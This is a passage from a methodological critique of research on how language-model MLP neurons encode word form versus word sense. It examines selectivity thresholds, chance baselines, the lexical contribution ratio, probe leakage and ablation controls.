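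Firing strength separates concepts far more often in some models than in others. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) describes the activation distributions for different concepts as having limited overlap. That description fits a BERT model fine-tuned to recognise 14 topics, where the overlap was below 25% in 86% of comparisons. In Llama-3.2-3B, which had no such training, the overlap between emotions was below 25% in only 4% of comparisons and above 75% in 42%. Neither study looked at word senses, and both use "neurons" to mean elements of the hidden state, not MLP neurons. To learn how often strength separates two senses of a word, someone would have to repeat the measurement inside the MLP layers, using sentences that share that word.

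### Cut-offs and chance

Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron sense-selective if its $d$ is above 2, and sense-blind if its $d$ is below 0.5 and its activation is above the median. They describe these cut-offs as the conventional values for large and small effects, but Cohen's values are 0.8 for large, 0.5 for medium and 0.2 for small. Their cut-off of 2 is two and a half times Cohen's value for a large effect, and a neuron with a $d$ of 0.45 can count as sense-blind even though its effect is close to medium.

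Neurons that miss the high cut-off can still carry the sense as a group, so the number of sense-selective neurons can understate how many encode it. For example, sixteen neurons with a $d$ of 0.5 and independent noise separate two senses as well as a single neuron with a $d$ of 2. In GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium, BERT and ELECTRA, between 0.49% and 0.88% of the neurons in each layer pass the cut-off, which Ait Hou and Hwa take as confirmation that a very sparse group of neurons encodes the sense.

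Chance also affects $d$, because each word has only 5 to 15 sentences per sense (10.3 on average). The rates below are new calculations, not figures from the study. They assume normally distributed activations with the same spread in both senses and $n$ sentences for each. If the neuron's activation doesn't depend on the sense, $d\sqrt{n/2}$ is distributed as the absolute value of a $t$ variable with $2n-2$ degrees of freedom.

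| Sentences per sense | No true difference: $d$ above 2 | No true difference: $d$ below 0.5 | True $d$ of 0.8: measured $d$ below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 55% | 29% |
| 8 | 0.13% | 67% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 72% | 25% |
| 15 | under 0.01% | 82% | 21% |

Even if none of GPT-2's 36,864 neurons responded to the sense of a word, about 11 would count as sense-selective by chance with ten sentences per sense, and about 490 with five sentences per sense.

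The normal distribution is only an approximation. Haider and colleagues found that activations for a single concept are close to normal for more than 90% of the hidden-state elements they tested in Llama, but MLP neuron activations have passed through a nonlinearity that cuts off or flattens negative values. Counting the neurons that separate the senses perfectly, with every activation for one sense above every activation for the other, avoids assuming normality. With five sentences per sense, one of the 126 ways to split the ten sentences into two equal groups puts the five highest activations together. If the sense labels were unrelated to the activations and no activations were tied, about 290 neurons in GPT-2 would be expected to separate the senses perfectly. With ten sentences per sense, the expected number is 0.4.

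Most of the reported sense-selective neurons are probably real. Their share is far above the chance rate for ten sentences, though below the rate for five. The study does not report how many words had each number of sentences. In the worst case that fits its average, 47% of the words would have 5 sentences per sense and the rest 15, and chance alone would produce a share of 0.6%. That case is unlikely, because the selection began with words that had at least eight sentences for each sense. Lowering the cut-off from 2 to 1.5 also produced evidence against chance: the number of neurons that passed roughly doubled, whereas under the normal model chance hits would more than triple at any of these sample sizes. The topic of the sentences could still explain some of the selectivity, since no cut-off on $d$ can separate topic from sense.

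The sense-blind label is much less reliable. With ten sentences per sense, a neuron with a true $d$ of 0.8, a large difference by Cohen's standard, gets the label about a quarter of the time. An individual neuron may therefore get it only because there is too little data. This matters if a researcher later ablates the neurons in each group or trains probes on them, because some neurons labeled sense-blind will respond differently to the two senses.

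### Form detectors

Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for neurons that respond to a word form without using the sense labels. They gave each neuron two scores for each word. Consistency is 1 minus the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the neuron's activations over all sentences with the word, and specificity is Cohen's $d$ between its activations at that word and at other words. The neurons with the highest product of the two scores are the word's form detectors. In GPT-2, 67.3% of the form detectors were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective.

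The 67.3% needs a comparison before it can count as strong evidence that these neurons ignore meaning. With ten sentences per sense, 72% of neurons with no sense difference would fall below 0.5. If every form detector had a true $d$ of 0.2, about 68% would. The figure therefore suggests that sense differences in form detectors are typically small, which supports the study's claim about the group, but it does not show that two-thirds of them ignore meaning and the rest do not. We would also need to know how many ordinary active neurons fall below 0.5, because if about two-thirds do, form detectors are not special in this respect.

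The 0.1% is more informative, since in GPT-2 between 0.72% and 0.88% of all neurons in each layer are sense-selective. Part of the gap comes from how the study picks form detectors, because any difference between the senses lowers a neuron's consistency. A neuron with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in both senses has a consistency of 0.5. If the averages are 3 and 1 instead, with the same spread within each sense, the overall standard deviation rises to 1.41 and the consistency falls to 0.29. The method therefore favours neurons that respond similarly to both senses, even though it uses no sense labels. Measuring consistency within each sense and averaging the two results would remove this preference, but it would require the labels again.

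### A baseline from shuffled labels

Shuffling the sense labels, as in the test for overlap, also gives the chance rates for $d$ without assuming a normal distribution. After each shuffle, the researcher records the shares of neurons with $d$ above 2 and below 0.5, then averages these shares over many shuffles and all the words to get the baseline. This baseline reflects the number of sentences for each word, the shape of each neuron's distribution and the correlations between neurons. If 0.75% of neurons pass the cut-off with the real labels and 0.13% with shuffled ones, about a sixth of the apparent sense-selective neurons are likely due to chance.

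Dravid and colleagues ran similar checks when they matched neurons between different models. They repeated the procedure on untrained networks, and on trained networks after breaking the alignment between the two models' inputs. The number of matches grew steadily with model size in the real comparison, but not in either check.

Shuffling cannot show that a neuron is blind, because a neuron can fail to exceed the baseline and still fire differently for the two senses. To show that a neuron is blind, the confidence interval for the signed $d$ must lie entirely between −0.5 and 0.5. With ten sentences per sense, an observed $d$ of 0 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.9 to 0.9 under the normal model. Even in this most favourable case, the interval needs about 31 sentences per sense to fit within the cut-offs. SemCor rarely has that many for both senses of a word, but CoarseWSD-20 does for "bank".

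## Separating the effect of the word from the effect of its meaning

Two uses of the same word in different senses have more similar MLP activations, on average, than two different words with the same meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa found this in all nine of their models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2-70B. Cosine similarity was highest for same-sense pairs, followed by cross-sense, synonym and unrelated pairs. The Jaccard index gave the same order in GPT-2. Magnitude divergence, which measures difference, gave the reverse order. The gap between cross-sense and synonym pairs remained significant (p < 0.001) after correction for multiple tests.

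This order shows which effect is larger, but not by how much.

### What the lexical contribution ratio measures

Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the four averages in one number, the lexical contribution ratio:

$$R=\frac{\text{cross-sense}-\text{synonym}}{\text{same-sense}-\text{unrelated}}$$

To see what it means, suppose that unrelated pairs have an average similarity of $b$, that sharing the word adds $w$, and that sharing the sense adds $s$. Same-sense pairs then have a similarity of $b+w+s$, cross-sense pairs $b+w$, and synonym pairs $b+s$. The baseline $b$ cancels, leaving

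$$R=\frac{w-s}{w+s},\qquad \frac{w}{s}=\frac{1+R}{1-R}$$

If $R$ is 1, the meaning adds nothing to the similarity, and if $R$ is 0, the word and the meaning add equally. An $R$ of 0.5 means that the word accounts for 75% of the similarity, three times as much as the meaning, though it is easy to misread as half.

The table gives $R$ for the six models with published values at several layers. The embedding column uses each model's input vectors as a baseline. The values of $w/s$ are new calculations.

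| Model | $R$, embeddings | $R$, layer 0 | $w/s$, layer 0 | Lowest $R$ | $w/s$ at lowest $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.713 | 0.735 | 6.5 | 0.290 | 1.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.720 | 0.751 | 7.0 | 0.270 | 1.7 |
| BERT | 0.778 | 0.662 | 4.9 | 0.209 | 1.5 |
| ELECTRA | 0.727 | 0.686 | 5.4 | 0.250 | 1.7 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 22 | 0.288 | 1.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 21 | 0.250 | 1.7 |

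In GPT-2, the word adds about 6.5 times as much similarity as the meaning in the first layer, but only 1.8 times as much in the last. The six models' lowest ratios are very close, even though the largest model has more than 100 times as many parameters as the smallest.

The decline is uneven. In LLaMA-2-13B, $R$ falls to 0.262 at layer 10, rises to 0.476 at layer 20 and then falls again. In ELECTRA, it reaches its minimum at layer 6 and is back up to 0.542 in the last layer. This may be because ELECTRA is trained to detect words that another model has swapped into a sentence, which requires information about which word is present.

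### When the effects are small

For LLaMA-2-70B, Ait Hou and Hwa report an average similarity of 0.117 for cross-sense pairs and 0.076 for synonym pairs, with an $R$ of 0.45. The difference $w-s$ is therefore 0.041, and $w+s$ is 0.041/0.45, or 0.091. The effect of the word, $w$, is then about 0.066, and the effect of its meaning, $s$, is about 0.025.

These estimates assume that a shared sense adds the same amount whether or not the word is also shared. The interaction term measures departures from this assumption:

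$$I=\text{same-sense}-\text{cross-sense}-\text{synonym}+\text{unrelated}$$

Ait Hou and Hwa found that the interaction was smaller than 0.04 in either direction in every model, and concluded that the effects are additive. But 0.04 is larger than the effect of meaning in LLaMA-2-70B. With an interaction of +0.04, a shared sense would add only 0.005 to the overlap between different words, but 0.045 between two uses of the same word. Sharing the word would add 0.046 between different senses, so form and meaning would matter about equally for two uses of one word. With an interaction of −0.04, a shared sense would add 0.045 between different words and 0.005 between two uses of the same word.

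The ratio $w/s$ depends on additivity, although the order of the four kinds of pair does not. A study should therefore report the interaction as a fraction of $s$ as well as in units of cosine similarity.

### The embedding baseline

To test whether the word's influence on the MLP layers simply comes from the input, Ait Hou and Hwa also computed $R$ from the token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up before its first layer. The values ranged from 0.71 to 0.89.

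These values are high almost by construction. "Bank" has the same embedding in every sentence, so same-sense and cross-sense pairs both have a cosine of 1, apart from differences in inflection or capital letters. The ratio then reduces to

$$R_{\text{emb}}=\frac{1-\text{synonym}}{1-\text{unrelated}}$$

This value is well below 1 only if synonyms have much more similar embeddings than unrelated words do. GPT-2's value of 0.713 means that a word's embedding is about 29% closer to a synonym's than to an unrelated word's. The value doesn't measure how the model handles the two senses of "bank", because the embedding doesn't depend on context.

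Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the word's influence is not merely inherited if $R$ in the MLP layers exceeds this baseline. At layer 0, $R$ exceeds the baseline in the six left-to-right models they compared, by 0.096 in LLaMA-2-13B and by at most 0.031 in the others. In BERT and ELECTRA, $R$ is below the baseline at layer 0. In GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, it falls below the baseline at layer 1. In Pythia-12B and LLaMA-2-13B, it is far below the baseline by layer 5, the next layer with a published value.

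By the study's criterion, nearly all the layers could be receiving the word's influence through the residual stream. Even the small excess at layer 0 may have little to do with learning, because passing vectors through a nonlinearity changes the cosines between them.

A more informative test would compare $R$ for the vector entering each MLP layer with $R$ for that layer's neurons. If the neurons had the higher value, the layer would be amplifying the influence of the word. The four kinds of pair have the same order in the outputs of the attention heads, at every layer of every model, so this order is not specific to MLP neurons.

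### Late context and inexact synonyms

Inexact synonyms make the effect of meaning look smaller than it is, as does context that clarifies the meaning only after the word in left-to-right models. One can estimate how much these two problems together could reduce the measured effect.

Suppose that the word and the meaning really add equal amounts, so that $R$ should be 0. In a share $q$ of cross-sense pairs, the deciding context comes too late, and these pairs score like same-sense pairs. Synonyms provide only a fraction $r$ of the similarity that an exact match in meaning would. The measured ratio is then

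$$R=\frac{1+q-r}{2}$$

If $q$ is 30% and $r$ is 70%, $R$ is 0.30, about the value in GPT-2's last layer. The interaction, $(1-q-r)\,s$, would not reveal the problem. It is zero here because late context and inexact synonyms lower the two estimates of the effect of meaning by the same amount. These values of $q$ and $r$ are invented, but both are plausible for natural sentences and WordNet synonyms.

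In GPT-2, overlap drops more from same-sense to cross-sense pairs for nouns than for verbs at every layer. The word is the same in both kinds of pair and only the sense changes, so the larger drop means that meaning has a stronger effect in nouns. Ait Hou and Hwa instead interpret it as a stronger effect of word identity. The drop may be smaller for verbs because GPT-2 can't use context that comes after the word, a limit that affects verbs most, or because verb senses are more closely related. If the difference between nouns and verbs were much smaller in BERT, which does use later context, the first explanation would be better.

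BERT and ELECTRA provide the best evidence that the word matters more than its meaning. They have no late context, yet their $R$ never falls below 0.209. If the word and its meaning had equal effects, synonyms would have to provide only 58% of the similarity of an exact match to produce that value. That is possible, given how loosely "lender" matches "bank", but the inexactness of the synonyms would have to explain the entire apparent difference between the two effects.

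A version of the ratio without synonyms would settle the question for these two models:

$$R_{\text{no-syn}}=\frac{\text{cross-sense}-\text{unrelated}}{\text{same-sense}-\text{unrelated}}=\frac{w}{w+s}$$

Ait Hou and Hwa computed this version for all 407 words and found that it changes across layers in much the same way as $R$. Its value matters more than how it changes across layers. In BERT and ELECTRA, a value above 0.5 would mean that the word adds more than the meaning does, and neither late context nor synonyms could explain the result. In GPT-2 it would be weaker evidence, because late context raises this version too.

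### Shared topics and related senses

Topic biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Two sentences about lenders often share a topic whether they use the same word or a synonym, while pairs that use the word in different senses seldom do. Part of $s$ is therefore an effect of topic, and removing that part would make the word look more important.

*Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context* (Garcia, 2021) shows how much the surrounding sentence matters. It tested models on 57 homonyms in Galician, Portuguese, English and Spanish. One set of sentences began "We're going to the airport by" and ended in "coach", "bus" or "bicycle". Other sentences used "coach" and "bus" in different contexts. The best transformers separated homonyms well when the contexts differed, but the models gave very similar vectors to words with different meanings when they appeared in otherwise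 identical sentences.

Garcia compared whole word vectors, but neurons probably behave similarly. If so, "coach" and "bicycle" would have high similarity despite being unrelated, because the text before them is the same. Ait Hou and Hwa took their synonym pairs from separate sentences. If they had put each synonym into the original sentence, the synonym pairs would almost certainly have scored higher, possibly higher than the cross-sense pairs.

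The effect of the word, $w$, may also include some effect of meaning, because many words have related senses. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared homonyms with words whose meaning has broadened, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device. In the middle layers of GPT-2, the average cosine distance between the two uses was 0.215 for 167 homonyms and 0.188 for 93 words with related senses. Relatedness made only a small difference, at least in the residual stream, where they measured it.

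Scott and colleagues' sentences also have the late-context problem. One pair contains "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". The models had processed only "The" before "bank" in the first sentence, and had not yet reached "deposit money" in the second. Much of the distance in such a pair comes from the different openings. Scott and colleagues did check whether position could explain their distances. In Llama-3.2-3B, "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat" had a median distance of 0.223 in the middle layers, compared with 0.546 for homonyms. But those two sentences contain the same words. Same-sense pairs from unrelated sentences would have been a better control, because they would show how much distance a change of context produces on its own.

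Scott and colleagues also found a reason to think that a model may distinguish two senses even when cross-sense similarity is high. In all three of their models, the distance between the senses peaked in the middle layers and then partly declined, while the next-token predictions kept moving apart. They obtained these predictions by applying the model's output matrix to the vector at each layer, and measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical predictions.

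| GPT-2, homonyms | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| KL divergence | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |

They kept only pairs for which the model made clearly different predictions, so some final divergence was guaranteed. But this selection does not explain why the vectors became more similar in the late layers. Similar vectors can still produce different predictions, because cosine similarity weights each direction by its size, and a small difference in the right direction can change the prediction completely.

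### The replication on Wikipedia text

SemCor's sentences are from the 1960s, so Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the comparison on the 20 nouns in CoarseWSD-20, using sentences from Wikipedia. In GPT-2, BERT and Pythia-1B, cross-sense pairs were again more similar than synonym pairs at every layer.

The sizes of the effects did not replicate as well. GPT-2's $R$ fell from 0.98 in the first layer to 0.57 in the last. Ait Hou and Hwa describe this as closely matching the fall from 0.74 to 0.29 on SemCor. But under the additive model, an $R$ of 0.57 means the word adds 3.7 times as much as the meaning, twice the SemCor ratio for the same layer. At 0.98 the ratio is about 99, so a shared meaning adds almost nothing.

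Poor synonyms may be responsible. They would explain why synonym pairs were hardly more similar than unrelated pairs in a few late layers. A good synonym is hard to find for a name such as Java, the programming language, and with only 20 nouns, a few such cases can shift the average considerably. The replication therefore supports the ranking of cross-sense and synonym pairs on modern text, but not a particular value of $R$.

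### A subspace for word identity

Ait Hou and Hwa then looked for the part of the activations that carries the word's identity. For each of 62 words, they averaged the activations at the word and at its synonym and subtracted one average from the other. In principle, this cancels the shared meaning and leaves the difference in form. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the 62 difference vectors varied most. They then removed the first 10, 20 or 50 of these directions from all the activations and measured the similarities again.

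| Model | Directions removed | Cross-sense minus synonym | $R$ | Printed change, cross-sense | Printed change, synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.65 | | |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 0.087 | 0.52 | +0.008 | −0.032 |
| GPT-2 | 20 | 0.047 | 0.41 | +0.019 | −0.054 |
| GPT-2 | 50 | −0.028 | below 0 | +0.031 | −0.116 |
| Pythia-1B | 0 | 0.097 | 0.59 | | |
| Pythia-1B | 10 | 0.062 | 0.47 | +0.016 | −0.019 |
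| Pythia-1B | 20 | 0.033 | 0.29 | +0.025 | −0.040 |
| Pythia-1B | 50 | −0.032 | below 0 | +0.037 | −0.092 |

The last two columns contradict the third. If cross-sense similarity rose by 0.019 and synonym similarity fell by 0.054, the gap in GPT-2 would widen from 0.119 to 0.192, but the table shows it shrinking to 0.047. Reversing both signs gives a gap of 0.046, and five of the six rows then match the third column to within 0.001. The signs are probably wrong, but the accompanying text repeats them and gives a reason why synonym similarity should fall.

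Removing 20 directions shrinks the gap by 61% in GPT-2 and 66% in Pythia-1B. Ait Hou and Hwa write that it reduces the gap by 37–51%, but those percentages describe the fall in $R$.

The result makes sense if the reversed signs are right. Under the additive model, removing 20 directions from GPT-2 lowers $w$ from about 0.151 to 0.081, while $s$ hardly changes, from 0.032 to 0.034. Pairs of different words become more similar whether or not they share a meaning, as expected if the directions mainly distinguish between words.

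The method itself produces some of this effect, though, because the directions come from differences between words and their synonyms, so removing them has to bring those words and synonyms closer together. Sixty-two difference vectors vary along at most 61 directions, and removing 50 leaves little of that variation. A stronger test would find the directions with one set of words and remove them for another. Removing the 20 directions with the most variance in ordinary text would also help, since a few dominant directions can largely determine cosine similarity whatever they represent.

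Twenty directions are less than 1% of the dimensions in either model, but each direction is a weighted combination of neurons and can involve every neuron in the layer. The word's identity may therefore be spread across far more than 1% of the neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa also tried to find the subspace without WordNet, by pairing 393 words with their nearest neighbours in GPT-2's embeddings. The resulting subspace had an overlap of 0.19 to 0.25 with the one found using WordNet, compared with 0.026 for random subspaces, so the second method recovered part of the first subspace, but far from all of it.

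### Token-detecting neurons

Researchers knew before this study that some neurons respond to particular words. *Neurons in Large Language Models* searched for them in OPT, a family of ReLU models. It counted a neuron as a token detector for a group of one to five tokens if the neuron fired at least 95% of the time when one of these tokens appeared, and if the group accounted for at least 95% of the neuron's activations. The tokens in a group were usually variants of one word, with different capital letters or endings.

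The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its neurons. They covered more than 10,000 tokens, and each layer mostly detected tokens that earlier layers had not. Any one word has only a few of these strict detectors at most, so they cannot account for much of the overlap between two senses when the active sets contain hundreds of neurons. Most of the word's influence must come from neurons that respond to it less exclusively.

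A token detector may also be sensitive to meaning. Of the CoarseWSD-20 training sentences that use "bank" in one of its two main senses, 96% use the financial sense. A neuron that fired for every financial "bank" and no river "bank" would therefore pass the 95% test.

Over 80% of the detectors wrote to the residual stream in a direction pointing away from the tokens that triggered them. A neuron that is active at "bank" in both senses may therefore be helping to remove information about the word instead of passing it on. This would fit the decline of $R$ with depth, but nobody has tested the connection. In contrast, the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap found adds one word in response to unrelated contexts. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single role or one clearly dominant role, but a role need not be tied to a word.

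### Changing the script, the wording and the language

So far, "the word" has meant both a dictionary item and a string of letters. Serbian lets us separate the two because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used this to vary script, wording and language in 300 sentences. It compared the sets of SAE features active in Gemma-3-27B at the last token of each sentence, using the Jaccard index averaged over all layers.

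| What differs | Sentences compared | Mean Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | 0.73 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| All three | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All three and meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

At layer 31, about 22 of the 16,384 features were active at a time. For sets of that size, a Jaccard index of 0.39 corresponds to about 13 shared features, and 0.13 to about five. Random sets would share almost none, whereas even unrelated sentences share a few. The difference between the two overlaps, about eight features, depends on meaning.

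A shared meaning therefore produces substantial overlap even when the sentences have no words in common. This does not contradict the main result of Ait Hou and Hwa, who compared single words in otherwise unrelated sentences. Karne compared sentences with the same overall meaning, at the last token, typically a full stop, which follows the whole sentence. Karne also measured SAE features rather than neurons, and did not include a condition with the same words and a different meaning, so the results cannot show whether form or meaning matters more.

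These results are a reason to be careful with additive models. Changing the script, wording and language separately lowers the Jaccard index from 1 by 0.27, 0.37 and 0.50 respectively. These drops add up to 1.14, which is more than the index can fall, while changing all three together lowers it by only 0.61.

The average overlap can also hide features that depend on the script. Some features fired for the same content in English and Russian and had labels that described that content. At layer 53, 25.6% of these features did not fire for Serbian sentences in Latin script, and 34.6% did not fire for the same sentences in Cyrillic.

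The same method could divide $w$ into an effect of spelling and an effect of the word itself. The Serbian word "kosa", written "коса" in Cyrillic, can mean hair or a scythe. A sentence about hair in one script and a sentence about a scythe in the other would contain the same word with different spelling and different tokens. If the MLP activations at the two occurrences were still more similar than those of synonyms, identical input vectors could not be the reason.

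## Testing whether shared and distinct neurons affect the model's behaviour

A neuron can be active on the word "bank" in both senses and still have no effect on the model's predictions. Later layers may not use what it adds to the residual stream, or another neuron may cancel it. A neuron that separates the two senses perfectly may also have no effect. Overlap and selectivity measure only how activations correlate with sentences, so they cannot rule this out.

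Besides measuring overlap, researchers use probes (simple classifiers trained to predict a word's sense from the activations of a group of neurons), ablation (replacing activations with zero or an average) and activation patching (copying activations from the model's run on one sentence into its run on another). A probe doesn't change anything inside the model, so its success shows only that the neurons carry information about the sense, not that the model uses it.

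### Reading the sense from a group of neurons

Ait Hou and Hwa trained logistic regression probes to tell a word's two senses apart. The probes were 91.1% accurate with sense-selective neurons, 68.9% with random neurons and 41.9% with sense-blind neurons. When the probes had to recognise the word form instead, their accuracy was about 85% with all three groups.

Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that blind neurons encode form but not sense. But the 85% accuracy on form does not set blind neurons apart, since random and selective neurons encode form equally well. They also call the 41.9% accuracy on sense near chance, which is odd because guessing between two equally common senses should be right half the time.

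Leave-one-out testing may explain the probes' low score. In this method, the researcher holds out one sentence, trains the probe on the rest, tests it on the held-out sentence and repeats this for every sentence. Suppose a neuron has activations of 1 and 3 in two money sentences and also 1 and 3 in two river sentences, so its sense selectivity is 0. If we hold out the money sentence at 3, the remaining money sentence is at 1 and the river sentences average 2. The probe learns that low activation means money and labels the held-out sentence as river. If we hold out the money sentence at 1, the probe learns that high activation means money and is wrong again. The same happens with the river sentences, so the probe gets all four wrong.

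Choosing neurons because their averages match across all the sentences therefore pushes leave-one-out accuracy below chance. The effect is in the same direction but weaker for real sense-blind neurons, whose selectivity can be as high as 0.5. Ait Hou and Hwa do not mention choosing the neurons again each time they held out a sentence.

For selective neurons, the same procedure makes accuracy too high. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* uses the terms circular analysis and "double dipping" for choosing what to study and drawing conclusions about it from the same data. Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues (2016) simulated this problem with pure noise in *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*. They generated 20,000 random features for each of 160 samples and split the samples into two classes unrelated to the features. Their classifier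 was right 91% of the time when they selected features on all the data, but between 45% and 56% of the time when they selected features on the training data alone.

The 91.1% for selective neurons is nearly identical only by coincidence, and noise is unlikely to fully explain it, because an average word has about 286 selective neurons in GPT-2, while chance would produce about 11 with ten sentences per sense. But even truly selective neurons look more selective on the sentences used to choose them than on new ones. The size of this inflation is unknown, and it will be largest for the words with the fewest sentences.

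### Weak neurons in combination

Ait Hou and Hwa also trained probes on the 20 nouns in CoarseWSD-20, this time dividing the sentences into five parts and testing on each part in turn. For GPT-2, probes using the most selective quarter of the neurons were 89.8% accurate, compared with 88.3% for all neurons and 83.6% for sense-blind neurons. Results for Pythia-1B were similar, at 89.3% for selective neurons and 84.6% for sense-blind neurons.

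Neurons labelled "sense-blind" scored 41.9% in one experiment and 83.6% in the other, which used CoarseWSD-20. That dataset has far more sentences for most of its words, so a probe can learn to combine many weak signals, and the distortion from holding out a single sentence disappears. Some of the 83.6% comes from unequal sense frequencies, since always choosing the most common sense is right about two-thirds of the time. Even so, the neurons must carry a lot of information about the sense or the topic that goes with it. Topic is a serious possibility because fastText, a simple classifier, did at least as well on this dataset without a language model.

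Two neurons can each be nearly useless on their own and perfect together, as in this invented example:

| Sentence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Money | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Money | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| River | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| River | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| River | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Each of the two neurons has a sense selectivity of only 0.28 because its activation varies so much from sentence to sentence. But their activations vary together, so the difference between them always identifies the sense. Anyone who screens neurons one by one would classify both as insensitive to word sense.

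In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) developed a way to study such combinations. They trained probes for more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models, limited each probe to at most $k$ neurons, and scored the probes on held-out text for different values of $k$. In early layers, they found small groups of neurons that identified properties no single neuron did, such as the presence of the compound "social security". Each neuron in these groups also responded to many unrelated phrases.

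The same method would work for word senses. If accuracy is already high at $k=1$ and barely rises with larger $k$, a few neurons carry the sense. If accuracy climbs steadily to $k=500$, the sense is spread across many neurons, and dividing neurons into selective and blind groups misses most of it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the result depends on the negative examples. A probe trained to separate politicians' names from random words may learn to recognise people, not politicians. For "bank", the negative examples should therefore use the word in its other sense and, where possible, be on the same topic.

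### Removing selective, blind and random neurons

For the ablation test, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced each chosen neuron's activation at the target token with its average over the dataset, in all layers at once. They measured the change in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Higher perplexity means worse predictions. The table gives the changes for GPT-2, averaged over 53 words with 142 neurons in each group. Specificity is the absolute difference between the changes for the two senses.

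| Ablated neurons | Change, sense A | Change, sense B | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 | 0.24 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 | 2.52 |
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 | 0.66 |

Ablating either selective group mainly affects that group's own sense, as expected if the model uses these neurons to tell the senses apart. Ait Hou and Hwa report that selective ablation is 6.6 times as specific as blind ablation. That figure averages the two groups, and most of it comes from sense B. The neurons for sense A are 2.8 times as specific as the blind group and only about twice as specific as the random group.

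The random group is the more useful comparison. Its specificity of 0.32 is the baseline without any selection, and it is above zero because absolute differences don't cancel when averaged. Blind neurons are slightly lower, at 0.24. Ablating random neurons also lowered perplexity on sense A by 0.64, a larger change than the 0.55 from ablating the neurons selective for that sense. Ait Hou and Hwa give no confidence intervals for these changes, and a difference of half a point is hard to trust without results for many random groups.

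Removing the blind neurons raises perplexity more than removing the random group does, by 0.57 on sense A and 0.49 on sense B. We would expect a similar loss on both senses if the blind neurons carry the word form. Since the comparison uses only one random group, it is weak evidence against the reading that blind neurons do almost nothing.

Perplexity is also an imprecise measure in a left-to-right model. A change at "bank" can only affect the predictions that follow it, so a sentence that ends in "bank" cannot show any effect. Ait Hou and Hwa's second measure tests word sense more directly. On held-out sentences, they checked whether GPT-2 gave more probability to words that fit the right sense, such as "loan" and "account" for the financial bank or "river" and "shore" for the other. The intact model was right 73% of the time. Accuracy fell by 8 percentage points without the selective neurons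 and by less than 1 point without the blind ones. Guessing would give 50%, so removing the selective neurons eliminated about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. This is the best causal evidence in the study that selective neurons matter for word sense.

Ratios can make small effects look large. For the word "match", ablating selective neurons in layer 6 was 5.5 times as specific as ablating blind neurons, but the specificities were only 0.055 and 0.010 perplexity points. Across ten words the ratio ranged from 5 to 72, though a little noise can change it greatly when the denominator is close to zero.

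### Smaller effects in larger models

Ait Hou and Hwa also used KL divergence to measure how far ablation moved the whole distribution of predictions. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating selective neurons moved the distribution three to five times as far as ablating blind or random ones. In the models with 12 and 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. The divergences were between 0.0001 and 0.001. For a prediction split evenly between two tokens, a divergence of 0.001 corresponds to a shift from 50% to about 52%.

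The falling ratio could mean that larger models spread the sense over more neurons, so the 50 or so most selective ones matter less. Larger models may also have more ways to recover the information lost when neurons are removed. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) concluded that some of its models used later layers to recover from damage to earlier ones. Removing the neurons it had linked to syntax, in both attention and MLP layers, lowered accuracy by only about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random neurons. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the model does not normally use a neuron.

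Ablating two groups with the same number of neurons can also disturb the model by different amounts. If a neuron's activation is 6 for the financial "bank" and its average is 1, mean ablation changes it by 5. If another neuron's activation is 1.2 with the same average, mean ablation changes it by 0.2. Random groups should therefore match the chosen group both in number of neurons and in how much ablating them changes the layer's output.

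The choice of average determines what the ablation removes. Blind neurons have nearly the same activation in both senses of a word, so replacing their activations with their average over sentences containing "bank" would change them very little, and the test would find no effect even if these neurons affect the model's behaviour. An average over all words, as in Ait Hou and Hwa's study, also removes information about the word's form. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) used a third option in one of its tests, replacing neurons' activations in one language with their averages in another. The equivalent for senses would be to replace neurons' activations at the financial "bank" with their averages at the river "bank". This changes the part of the activation related to sense and leaves the part that both senses share.

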